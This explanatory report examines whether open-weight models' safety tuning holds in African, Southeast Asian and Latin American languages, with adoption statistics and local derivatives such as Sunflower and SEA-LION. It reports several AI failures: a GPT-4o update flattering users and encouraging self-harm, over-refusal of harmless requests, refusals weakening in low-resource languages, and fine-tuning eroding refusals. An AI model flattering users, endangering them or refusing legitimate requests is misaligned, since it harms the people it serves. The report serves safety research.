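# How well the safety training of open AI models holds in African, Southeast Asian and Latin American languages

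## How safety tuning works and why language can weaken it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter as far as the licence allows. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models, and developers in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America build chatbots and advice services on them. Most of these models have had safety tuning, which trains them to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The companies did most of that training in English and a few other large languages. Someone who writes in Hausa or Quechua therefore depends on refusals that the model learned mainly in English, and how well those carry over has to be tested.

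The problem differs by region. Many African languages, including Hausa, Yoruba, Somali and Amharic, have little text online. In Southeast Asia, national languages such as Indonesian, Vietnamese and Thai mostly have plenty of text, while regional ones such as Javanese have little. Most Latin Americans speak Spanish or Portuguese, which are both large languages, so the doubt there is mainly about whether safety training holds in Indigenous languages such as Quechua and Guarani. Research on Hindi or Korean is relevant to these regions only where it tests a mechanism that should work the same way everywhere.

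### From raw text to refusals

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and whatever command it has of Thai or Hausa. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a corpus of trillions of tokens with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. The company filtered out some harmful material, especially on hazardous biology. After pretraining alone, a model continues whatever text it is given and has no settled tendency to refuse requests.

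Models learn to refuse mostly in post-training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) uses "safety alignment" to mean only the part of post-training aimed at reducing harmful outputs, which consists of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training. In SFT, trainers adjust the model's weights until it imitates example answers to a set of requests. Some of the requests are harmful, and the example answers to those are refusals.

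Preference training works from pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to score answers from people's choices, and the main model then trains towards high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the scoring model and minimizes this quantity directly:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

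Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer probability $\pi$, and a frozen copy made before this stage gives it probability $\pi_0$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts. The bracket grows as the model, compared with the frozen copy, gives more probability to the refusal relative to the harmful answer.

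The formula has no term for language. If every $x$ in the training set is in English, training affects the model's answers in Somali only by changing weights that both languages use.

Safety training in English partly carries over to other languages because models represent meaning partly in common across languages, but the effect is weaker in lower-resource languages. In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) translated 100 English preference pairs on safety questions with Google Translate and measured how much more strongly three small models favoured the safe answer in each of six languages. The preference was much weaker in the lower-resource languages. Clumsy machine translation may account for some of that, but research on model internals also suggests weaker carry-over. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found only weak links between local-language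 prompts and the safety patterns a model learned in English.

### What a download includes and what stays behind

A developer who downloads an open model gets the weights, usually with a licence and a model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that most releases leave out the training code and data, and that usage policies are often missing or non-binding. So a team in Nairobi generally can't look up how much Swahili went into the safety tuning and has to test the model instead.

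When a company releases a model's weights, the protections around its hosted version stay with the company. These include filters on what goes in and comes out, monitoring that can lead to a banned account, and the system prompt, which is a set of instructions the company places before every conversation. Developers can write a new system prompt and install a filter, but they have to know that these are missing. OpenAI warns in its model card that some developers will need extra safeguards to match those in its own products. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a filter released with the weights protects only those who leave it on.

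DeepSeek's hosted service for the R1 model has a safety layer that the downloadable model lacks. The service compares each user message with a list of risky keywords. When a message matches, a second model, DeepSeek-V3, reviews the conversation against written safety standards and decides whether to retract it. On 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports unsafe answers to 25.2% without this system and 8.5% with it, though rejections rose from 5.6% to 27.3%. On a translated version of the test in 50 languages, the safety score was 74.2 out of 100 without the system and 85.9 with it. The figures without the system apply to anyone who downloads R1 and adds no safeguards, and DeepSeek advises developers to build a similar check.

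DeepSeek also concluded that R1 has no obvious language-specific weakness, since no language scored below 60. This offers limited reassurance, because the scoring gives a rejection four points out of five even when it is irrelevant to the question, and the fifty commonly used languages tested leave out most of those spoken in the three regions.

Developers also can't take back an open model once they release it. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It can't do the same for its open model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded over three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

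People who download an open model can train it further, which is how derivatives such as Llama models given extra training in Yoruba are made. This training can weaken refusals, even when all the new data is harmless. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites an experiment in which teaching a safety-tuned model a new language weakened its refusals. This is a problem for local developers, because teaching the model a language is often the purpose of their work.

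### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data for training, however many people speak it. Researchers often use the term more loosely. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers that use it and found that the most common criterion was data. Others were speaker numbers, software tools, money and the supply of experts. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) objects that the label has no agreed threshold, that researchers have applied it to Chinese and Arabic, and that they should collect data for languages with millions of speakers instead of complaining about the lack of it. The objection about thresholds is fair, but the definition by data is the useful one for explaining how today's models behave, because a model can only learn from text that somebody has already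 collected.

The amount of web text in a language is only loosely related to how many people speak it. FineWeb2, a public collection of web text in languages other than English, has 261.5 billion words of Spanish and 60.3 billion of Indonesian, according to *FineWeb2* (2025). It has only 0.57 billion words of Swahili, a lingua franca across East Africa, or about one for every 460 in Spanish. Hausa, Somali, Javanese and Quechua are not among the 80 languages with the most text in the collection.

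"Low-resource" covers a wide range of languages, so a result for one is weak evidence about another. Javanese has tens of millions of speakers in Indonesia, a country that has produced a large amount of Indonesian text. Quechua has millions of speakers, but Spanish has displaced Indigenous languages from much of online life. For Somali, *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) found 81 megabytes of text in one widely used corpus and about 505 million tokens in a newer one, of which 17.3% were exact duplicates. Hausa is not on the FineWeb2 list, yet GPT-4o does better in it than in most African languages.

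### Why coverage is thin

The shortage begins with the web. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), and languages of poorer countries are scarce online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. Models are less competent in languages with less text online. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 85.9% in Spanish, 84.3% in Indonesian, 72.3% in Swahili and 62.4% in Yoruba on a professionally translated multiple-choice knowledge test. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 50.1% in Yoruba. A model that misreads exam questions in a language will presumably misread some harmful requests in it too.

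Tokenization adds to the problem. Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into pieces called tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary that its makers derived from a sample of text. Common English words get one token each. Words that were rare in the sample break into fragments, and characters from a script that the sample barely covered can break into single bytes.

Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, ran 11 tokenizers over the same sentences in 19 African languages. With the vocabulary that gpt-oss uses, English needs 1.22 tokens per word. Hausa needs 1.35 times as many and Swahili 1.54 times. Amharic, in the Ge'ez script, needs 7.36 times as many, so a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 English words but only 14,000 Amharic ones. For someone running the model on their own hardware, that means slower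 answers and shorter conversations. The script itself isn't the obstacle. Gemma 4, whose larger vocabulary seems to cover Ge'ez properly, brings the Amharic multiple down to 2.47, against 9.68 for Llama 3.1. (These ratios compare tokens per word, and an Amharic word often carries more than an English one, so the multiple for a whole message is probably somewhat lower.)

It is less clear whether fragmented text also weakens refusals. Lemofouet and colleagues list fragmentation among the causes of poor transfer. But Somide found essentially no correlation between the number of tokens a language needs and GPT-4o's accuracy across 15 African languages (r = 0.04). Amharic averaged 59% despite heavy fragmentation, and Wolof averaged 37% with hardly any. This suggests that the amount of training text matters more than how finely the tokenizer splits it, but Somide measured accuracy, so the finding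 may not apply to refusals.

Safety tuning also needs people to write example refusals and choose between pairs of answers, and they must know the language well enough to tell a threat from a proverb. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) notes that few studies train on multilingual safety data. The usual substitute is machine-translated English data, but translation can change what a sentence means and whether it is harmful. An early study, *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024), found little or no improvement from safety training on data translated into low-resource languages.

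### Refusal, harmful compliance and deflection

A model can refuse a harmful request by explicitly declining it, comply by giving substantive help, or deflect by producing an answer that neither refuses nor helps. Deflection usually happens because the model misunderstood the request or wrote incoherently. The refusal rate is the share of requests the model refuses. The harmful-compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share it complies with. The refusal gap is the refusal rate in English minus the rate in another language on the same requests.

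Suppose a tester sends a model the same 100 harmful requests in English and in two other languages. The numbers are invented.

| | Refusals | Harmful compliance | Deflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| Language A | 60 | 6 | 34 |
| Language B | 60 | 30 | 10 |

Both languages have a refusal gap of 30 points. In Language A, the model gives harmful help no more often than in English; it only gives confused replies more often. In Language B, it gives harmful help five times as often as in English. Because the three outcomes add up to 100%, the rise in harmful compliance equals the refusal gap minus the rise in deflection. This is 30 − 30 = 0 points for A and 30 − 6 = 24 points for B. A tester who records only "refused" and "not refused" would give the two languages the same score.

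*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticizes existing benchmarks for judging safety only by whether a model refuses, which confuses unsafe answers with ungrammatical ones. Shen and colleagues had already seen answers become less relevant in low-resource languages. DeepSeek used three labels (safe, unsafe and rejected) but had no separate label for irrelevant answers.

Deflecting a request doesn't make a model safe. A person in distress who gets a garbled reply receives no dangerous instructions, but also no helpline number. Deflection may also be temporary, because a derivative model trained on more text in the language may understand the requests that used to cause confusion, and will then either refuse them or comply.

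Safety tests also need harmless requests, because a model that declines everything has a perfect refusal rate. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal. Yoon and colleagues asked four large open-weight models harmless questions that sound alarming, in English and five other languages including Vietnamese and Thai, and compared the answers with those of copies whose refusal mechanism they had removed. An AI judge that assessed only helpfulness tended to prefer the altered copy more often outside English. Safety tuning therefore reduced helpfulness more in the other languages, and in most of them it also gave users less protection.

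### Three safeguards that can fail separately

To be safe, a deployed system must give truthful answers as well as refuse harmful requests, and refusal rates don't measure truthfulness. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in which gpt-oss-20b, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. The answer was wrong, but declining to answer would have been over-refusal, because asking whether a product is safe is legitimate.

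The third safeguard is filtering. A guard model, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, can catch what the main model lets through, as DeepSeek's review step did. It can also miss a harmful request in Swahili that the main model would have refused, or block a harmless one. A keyword list works only in languages whose words are on it. Good results for one safeguard in a language therefore don't show that the other two work in that language, though a shortage of training text can weaken all three.

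## Statistics on which models people use

Microsoft regularly publishes estimates of AI use in 147 economies, including most of Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) used generative AI at the end of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. The report also estimates DeepSeek's share of the AI market in each country. The adoption and market-share estimates describe people who use chatbots and include few of the developers who build on downloaded models.

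### From Windows logs to country estimates

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft turns the diagnostic logs it receives from Windows computers into national figures. The company starts with the share of Windows users who visit any of 19 AI sites and apps, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta's assistant and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen. It excludes anyone with less than 90 minutes of usage in a month. In countries where unusually few people agree to share their logs, it blends the local figure with the global average.

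That gives a figure for Windows users only, so the next step scales it to the whole population aged 15 to 64:

$$D = u \times d \qquad M = m \times D \qquad S = D + M - DM$$

Here $u$ is the share of Windows users who use AI, $d$ is a factor for how common computers are in the country, and $m$ is the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. $D$ and $M$ are the estimated shares of people who use AI on a computer and on a phone. $S$ is the published figure. Subtracting $DM$ avoids double-counting people who use both. Suppose 30% of a country's Windows users use AI, $d$ is 0.2 and $m$ is 1.5. Then $D$ is 6%, $M$ is 9% and $S$ is about 14.5%.

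The assumptions matter most in poor countries. The factor $d$ is a rescaled number, which Misra and colleagues set to 0.1 for the country with the fewest computers per head and to 1 for those near the top. They chose a minimum of 0.1 because estimates for the poorest countries would otherwise look unrealistically low. That may be sensible, but a minimum of 0.2 would have nearly doubled the estimate for the country with the fewest computers per head. The phone figure assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers as they split their web browsing, which is hard to check. If a country's mobile ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, the method uses the regional average instead, so it may undercount AI use in places where nearly everyone is online by phone.

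Many African countries also have no estimate of their own. Misra and colleagues had enough data for separate estimates in 111 economies and grouped the rest by region. Burundi, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda form one group, so the 6.8% listed for Ethiopia, Somalia and Uganda is a single estimate for the whole group. Nigeria, where most Yoruba speakers live, has the same figure as eleven other West African countries. Rankings of countries within a group therefore don't reflect measured differences between them.

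### How many people use AI

Microsoft has updated the figures twice since the end of 2025. The first update is *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The second is a report on the second quarter, which MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) dates to 21 September. The second-quarter figures below come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

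| Share of working-age people using AI | World | Global North | Global South | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

Microsoft describes AI adoption as growing about twice as fast in the North as in the South, which is true in percentage points. Relative to its starting level, the share of people using AI grew at nearly the same pace in both, rising by about 26% in the North and 24% in the South between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The gap in percentage points is therefore widening, even though the number of users in the South is growing quickly.

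The averages hide large differences within each region. These are some of the figures for the second half of 2025 from the country table in Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, with an asterisk for regional averages:

| Africa | Southeast Asia | Latin America |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa 21.1% | Singapore 60.9% | Costa Rica 26.5% |
| Senegal 12.9% | Vietnam 23.5% | Colombia 22.0% |
| Zambia 12.3% | Malaysia 19.7% | Chile 20.8% |
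| Côte d'Ivoire 11.7% | Philippines 18.3% | Mexico 17.8% |
| Nigeria 9.3%* | Indonesia 12.7% | Brazil 17.1% |
| Kenya 8.1% | Thailand 10.7% | Peru 14.7% |
| Ethiopia 6.8%* | Myanmar 9.1% | Bolivia 11.6% |
| Rwanda 6.3% | Cambodia 5.1% | Paraguay 11.0% |

Some of these figures have risen since. South Africa reached 23.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to IT-Online, a South African news site. Thailand reached 13.4% in the second quarter, according to a September 2026 report on RYT9, a Thai news site.

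None of these figures show which language people write in. In Bolivia, Peru and Paraguay, where AI use is towards the lower end for Latin America, many people speak Quechua or Guarani, but AI users may write almost entirely in Spanish. A Kenyan user may write in English, Swahili or a mixture. The number of people exposed to weak safety training in a local language is therefore smaller than the number of AI users, but Microsoft's data can't show by how much.

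In countries where few people have internet access, those who are online seem to use AI about as much as people online elsewhere. Misra and colleagues divided each country's figure by the share of its people with internet access. In Zambia, 12% of working-age people used AI in the first half of 2025, but 34% of those online did. Across the 15 countries with the lowest internet access (leaving out those with only a regional estimate), the average was 23% of people online, against 20% elsewhere. Their conclusion that access is the main barrier seems broadly right, though the minimum value of $d$ raises the estimates for countries with few computers, and dividing by a small online population magnifies any error.

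### DeepSeek's share

DeepSeek is the only company whose share Microsoft reports country by country. Microsoft gives exact figures for four countries: 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It shows the rest on a map in bands such as 11–15% and 16–20%. Microsoft also says that DeepSeek use is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions, presumably excluding China.

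Press accounts give more precise but conflicting figures for Africa. AM 590 The Answer's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* puts DeepSeek's share at 11% to 14% in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger. The *Financial Times*, in *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west*, gives 18% for Ethiopia and 17% for Zimbabwe. The figures fall in different bands, so rounding can't explain the difference. Microsoft's report has no exact African figure that could show which account is right. The *Financial Times* may have had unpublished numbers, since Microsoft's president spoke to the newspaper for the article. For Ethiopia, a range of 11% to 18% is about as precise as the published evidence allows.

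Even the higher estimate of DeepSeek's market share in Ethiopia implies few users. If 6.8% of working-age Ethiopians use AI and DeepSeek has 18% of that market, about 1.2% of working-age Ethiopians use DeepSeek. With an 11% share, it would be about 0.7%. The same calculation for Cuba gives about 3%. These estimates treat market share as a share of users. The method paper gives a formula for overall AI use but not for a single product's share.

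The report gives no exact DeepSeek figure for Southeast Asia, and its only one for Latin America is Cuba's. Cuba is a poor guide to its neighbours because US services face restrictions there. The *Financial Times* lists the ten countries with the largest DeepSeek shares. The list includes Cuba, Ethiopia, Zimbabwe and Eritrea, but no Southeast Asian country and no other Latin American one. Any estimates Microsoft had for Indonesia, Vietnam, Brazil or Mexico were therefore below Zimbabwe's 17%.

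The estimates could be too high or too low. DeepSeek does best in some of the countries where Microsoft has the least data. Misra and colleagues warn that their logs are limited in Russia, Iran and partly China. In Africa, the estimates may be too low. According to AM 590 The Answer, DeepSeek tends to be popular where it is the default chatbot on phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei. Windows logs don't record what people do on those phones, and scaling up desktop use by general web traffic would miss an app that is popular mainly because it came with the phone.

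Microsoft also competes with the companies it is measuring, since its own chatbot, Copilot, is one of the 19 products on the list. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, used the DeepSeek findings to argue that Chinese state subsidies undercut American firms and that development banks should invest in response, as heise's *Microsoft warns of China's dominance in emerging markets* reports. The company has banned its own employees from using DeepSeek, according to ClickOrlando's story on the Microsoft report (2026). A high DeepSeek share in Africa helps Smith's case. This isn't evidence that anyone adjusted the numbers, and Microsoft has published its method and country data, but outsiders can't check the underlying logs. Misra and colleagues compared their results with Google searches for ChatGPT and found strong interest in several developing countries, including Peru. That comparison supports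 the figures on overall use but doesn't test DeepSeek's share.

### Chatbots, APIs and downloaded weights

People can use a DeepSeek model through the company's chatbot or through an app built on the model. The app's developer either pays to send messages to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, or downloads the weights and runs them on a machine they own or rent. The protections around the model differ across these three routes, even if the model is the same.

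| | Who runs the model | Safeguards around it | Do Microsoft's figures count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's chatbot | The company | The company's system prompt, filters and account bans | Yes, if it is one of the 19 products |
| API | The company or a cloud host | The developer's system prompt, plus any filters and monitoring the host applies | Mostly no |
| Downloaded weights | The developer | Only what the developer adds | No |

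Many of the safeguards on a model used through an API depend on who hosts it. A company that serves its own model can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. But anyone with enough hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, and may apply none of the original company's filters. A developer in Jakarta who switches to a cheaper host could lose a safeguard while still using the same model.

DeepSeek's market share counts people who visit its own site or app, where the company can run the filtering system described in the previous section. These users depend on the model's weights plus a filter, so the 18% share in Ethiopia doesn't show how many Ethiopian AI users depend on the weights alone. How well the filter works in Amharic is a separate question.

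Open models can matter even if their share is low, because Microsoft counts only visits to listed sites. For example, a farming advice service that answers questions in Swahili over a messaging app, using a Llama model on a rented server, could have a hundred thousand users and add nothing to the count. The list includes a few services built on other companies' models, such as the tutoring app Khanmigo, but most apps of this kind are missing. Visits to Meta's assistant also don't show how many developers have downloaded Llama.

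Counting downloads gets closer to what developers do, but the figure that Casper and colleagues give for gpt-oss-120b, for example, is a worldwide total. Download counts also differ from actual use, because an automated system may fetch the same files every time it restarts, while a single download can serve a national health ministry. Counts of derivative models show how often developers adapt a base model, but many derivatives are experiments that nobody uses. API traffic is a better measure of activity, but one provider's traffic reflects its own customers, and the server making a request may be in a different country from the person asking the question. Microsoft's reports don't cover any of these three measures, so its regional shares can't show whether developers in Lagos or La Paz prefer Qwen, Llama or Gemma.

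The type of access also determines which version of a model people get. People who use a company's chatbot get a new model as soon as the company switches, while someone who downloaded R1 in early 2025 keeps that version until they replace it. The safety experiments in later sections mostly tested models that newer releases have since overtaken. Their results may no longer apply to a company's current chatbot, but they still apply to anyone running the version the researchers tested. A derivative's name may not reveal which version it was built from, so a developer has to check the base model before relying on a published result.

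### Why people choose these models

The simplest explanation for DeepSeek's popularity is that the chatbot is free. Microsoft points out that users don't need a credit card or a paid upgrade, which matters in countries where few people have cards. Politics also explains some of it, because American alternatives are restricted or hard to reach in Cuba, Iran and Russia. Few people use DeepSeek in places like South Korea and Israel, where local or established products already serve them well.

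Microsoft also credits the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. The licence matters little to people who only use the chatbot, but it matters a great deal to companies such as phone makers and telecom operators, which can build the model into their products without negotiating with DeepSeek. According to Microsoft, Huawei and other Chinese technology companies promoted DeepSeek in Africa through partnerships and by integrating it with telecom services. Microsoft doesn't specify whether the operators send messages to DeepSeek's own service or run the weights on their own servers. This affects safety, because DeepSeek can filter messages sent to its service, but operators that run the weights themselves have to supply the filter.

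Models with free weights still cost money to run. Large models need expensive graphics processors, and developers who can't buy them have to rent them from a cloud provider or pay for an API, usually in foreign currency. Smaller models run on cheaper machines, which is one reason to adapt them for local use. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends this approach, arguing that developing economies have most to gain from affordable, task-specific "small AI" adapted to local languages. However, adapting a model to a language usually means training it further, which can weaken its refusals.

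Basic infrastructure limits who can use AI. According to figures Microsoft collected for early 2026, 88.9% of people in the Global South have electricity, 65.7% use the internet and 48.2% have basic digital skills. In the Global North, the figures are 98.1%, 90.1% and 70.1%. The widest gap is in internet use, which fits Misra and colleagues' finding that many people in poorer countries take up AI once they are online.

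The effect of language is harder to separate from the other causes. Twelve of the 15 economies where AI use grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and early 2026 are in Asia. The share of people using AI rose by 36% in Thailand, 31% in Laos and about 25% in both Vietnam and Cambodia, in most cases from a low starting point. Microsoft attributes much of the growth to better support for local languages and cites rising scores on a knowledge test in 14 languages. But that test includes none of the main languages of those four countries. It does include Swahili and Yoruba, yet AI use rose by only 0.3 percentage points in Kenya and 0.6 in the group that includes Nigeria in the second half of 2025. Better language support may well help, but it doesn't seem to be enough where few people are online.

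The strongest evidence for a language effect comes from South Korea. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16 on the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. AI use rose from 25.9% to 30.7% of working-age people during the second half of 2025. That year also saw government programmes and a craze for AI-generated images, so the rise can't all be attributed to better Korean. Microsoft still expects use to rise as models improve in languages with little training data. If it does, more people will use these models in Hausa or Khmer, including people who now avoid doing so because the answers are poor, and any weakness in the models' refusals in those languages will affect more of them.

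## Local systems built on open models

Developers in all three regions have adapted open models to local languages and tasks. The best-documented system is Sunflower, a family of language models for Uganda. Sunbird AI, a non-profit research organization in Kampala, trained the first version from Alibaba's Qwen 3. Sunbird has published the weights, model cards and a technical report. The report and model cards include translation scores for dozens of languages but no refusal rate for any of them.

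### African systems

Uganda has about 40 languages, and commercial models handle many of them badly. Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sunflower* how ChatGPT misread an Acholi question about applying for a passport as one about distances, and gave a reply that was hard to understand. The paper's model, also called Sunflower, answered the question. The first two Sunflower models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, support English and 31 languages of Uganda and the surrounding region. People can use Sunflower through a web chat, and Techjaja, a technology site, describes WhatsApp integrations for farmers who would rather speak than type.

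Akera and colleagues concentrated on translation, but the government hopes people will use the model more widely. In an article on the October 2025 launch, Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance imagines a mother in Mbarara asking health questions in Runyankole and getting accurate answers. It also expects farmers to get crop advice and students to translate their study materials.

Ernest Mwebaze, one of Sunflower's developers, chose Qwen after trying Chinese and American models because he found it better at Ugandan languages, cheaper and easier to adapt, according to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in promoting Chinese models. Figures from Akera and colleagues only partly support his account. On a four-option multiple-choice test in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and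 Swahili, the unadapted Qwen3-32B averaged 28.2%, little better than guessing, while Google's much smaller Gemma-2-9B averaged 38.0%. In translation, Qwen scored higher than a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on one measure and lower on another. Qwen may still have learned more when trained on local text, which would matter more to a team that planned to train it further. Sunbird has since adapted a Google model too, in *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B*.

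Accounts of why African developers choose Chinese models repeatedly cite cost and control. The *New York Times* reported in August 2026 that thousands of them had turned to these models in the past year, according to an extract in Human Progress' *China's AI Is Surging Across Africa*. The extract contrasts models that anyone can download and modify with closed American ones that charge fees. A summary by a Chinese state outlet, 国际在线's *非洲的开发者们更愿意使用中国AI模型* (2026), adds that developers compared using a Chinese open model to owning a house and using a closed American one to renting. Developers who run an open model themselves also have to fix its safety problems themselves.

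Kenyan entrepreneur Sentai Simons seems to have chosen the model for his product, JibuDocs, because of cost. JibuDocs turns paper legal records into searchable databases. Simons told Xinhua that he tailored it with about a million legal files and spent roughly $25,000 on development and maintenance, and that a commercial service such as Anthropic's Claude would have cost more than $1 million. These are his own estimates, and Xinhua identifies the model only as Chinese. Harmful requests are probably a small part of the risk in a tool like this. A wrong date or a missing clause in a court file could do more damage, and a refusal test wouldn't detect such errors.

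Curacel, a Nigerian company that processes insurance claims and looks for fraud, uses GLM models from China's Zhipu AI alongside Western ones. It found that the Chinese models gave comparable results at lower cost in high-volume work such as data extraction and customer support. Xinhua doesn't say whether Curacel runs the models itself or pays for an API, so it is unclear who would be responsible for filtering.

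The stakes are higher in health. China Daily's *Chinese AI gains ground in Africa* (2026) describes Yotu Health, a Kenyan app that helps people monitor blood sugar and manage medication. Its makers used Atoms, a product of the Chinese company DeepWisdom that the newspaper calls a model. In the same article, the Kenyan computing researcher Lawrence Nderu argues that open-weight models let African teams host systems locally and protect sensitive data. Local hosting can keep patients' messages off a foreign company's servers, but that company's filters then can't screen them.

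AfriqueLLM is a family of research models for 20 African languages, with versions built on Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Other developers can build on these models, so if training on African languages removed some of the original models' refusals, later products could lack them too.

The two Chinese outlets don't discuss safety tests at any of the companies, which is normal for business reporting and isn't evidence that the companies ran none. Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied eight AI deployments in seven countries and 18 languages, partly through 17 interviews with developers and other experts. They found that safety was one of six factors that shaped the designs. But developers who care about safety may still lack tools that work in their languages. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) argues that teams in the Global South often use models off the shelf, with safety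 filters designed in English.

### Southeast Asian and Latin American systems

Southeast Asia has larger regional projects. AI Singapore develops SEA-LION for 11 languages, including Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese, Burmese and Khmer. Akera and colleagues describe its method as continued pretraining, which means training an existing model on more raw text, in this case from the region. The developers also expanded the vocabulary so that the tokenizer splits non-Latin scripts into fewer pieces. The fourth version, with 27 billion parameters, is meant to run where computing power is scarce.

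Sailor, from Sea AI Lab and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, applies continued pretraining to Qwen models. Its sizes range from 0.5 billion to 20 billion parameters, and the smallest can run on very modest hardware. Alibaba develops Qwen, but its research academy built SeaLLM on Meta's Llama 2, so a developer's nationality is a poor guide to its choice of base model. Both teams started from a strong multilingual model instead of training one from scratch.

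Sahabat-AI's first models, released in 2024 by the Indonesian companies Indosat and GoTo, covered Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese and started from SEA-LION's adaptations of Gemma and Llama. Google or Meta trained the original model, AI Singapore trained it further on regional text, and the Indonesian team then trained it again. A developer who adapts Sahabat-AI for a bank or a clinic adds a fourth round of training. Each round after the first can weaken refusals, so a safety result for the original Gemma or Llama is poor evidence about the final product.

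The Chinese company iFLYTEK offers a base model for the ASEAN countries that covers 10 languages, including Malay, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Thai. The company has partners in Laos, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI firms support local large language model development in emerging markets* (2026). One of them, a Malaysian broadcaster, uses the model for dubbing and translation. The article claims that the model performs about as well as the best international ones at a smaller size, but gives no test results. An iFLYTEK vice-president told Xinhua that the company had open-sourced its large model and that nearly 600,000 overseas developer teams could build on its tools. He didn't specify whether this includes the ASEAN version, so that version may not be open-weight in the sense used here.

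In Latin America, the most prominent project is Latam-GPT, which Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence leads with partners across the region. It builds on Llama 3.1, and most of its training text is in Spanish and Portuguese. In Brazil, Maritaca AI made its early Sabiá models partly by training Meta's first LLaMA further on Portuguese. Both projects aim to give models better knowledge of the region, but they do little for people who write in Quechua or Guarani.

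| System | Base model | Languages | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower (Uganda) | Qwen 3; newer versions use Qwen 3.5 or Gemma 4 | 31 and English; 67 to 69 in newer versions | Translation, questions, farming advice |
| JibuDocs (Kenya) | Unnamed Chinese model | Not stated | Legal records |
| Curacel (Nigeria) | GLM and Western models | Not stated | Insurance |
| AfriqueLLM | Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 | 20 African languages | Research |
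| SEA-LION (Singapore) | Several, including Gemma | 11 | General use in the region |
| Sahabat-AI (Indonesia) | SEA-LION versions of Gemma and Llama | Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese at first | General use in Indonesia |
| Sailor (Singapore) | Qwen | Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese, Malay, Lao | General use in the region |
| iFLYTEK's ASEAN model (China) | iFLYTEK's Spark | 10 | Business applications, translation |
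| Latam-GPT (Chile and partners) | Llama 3.1 | Mainly Spanish and Portuguese | General use in the region |

### From Qwen to a Ugandan farmer

Sunflower's documentation shows where a developer can lose or add safety between choosing a base model and releasing a system. The developer first chooses which version of the base model to start from. Sunflower's 14B and 32B models seem to start from versions of Qwen 3 that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, because Akera and colleagues took steps to preserve that training. These versions would also have had any safety tuning Alibaba had done.

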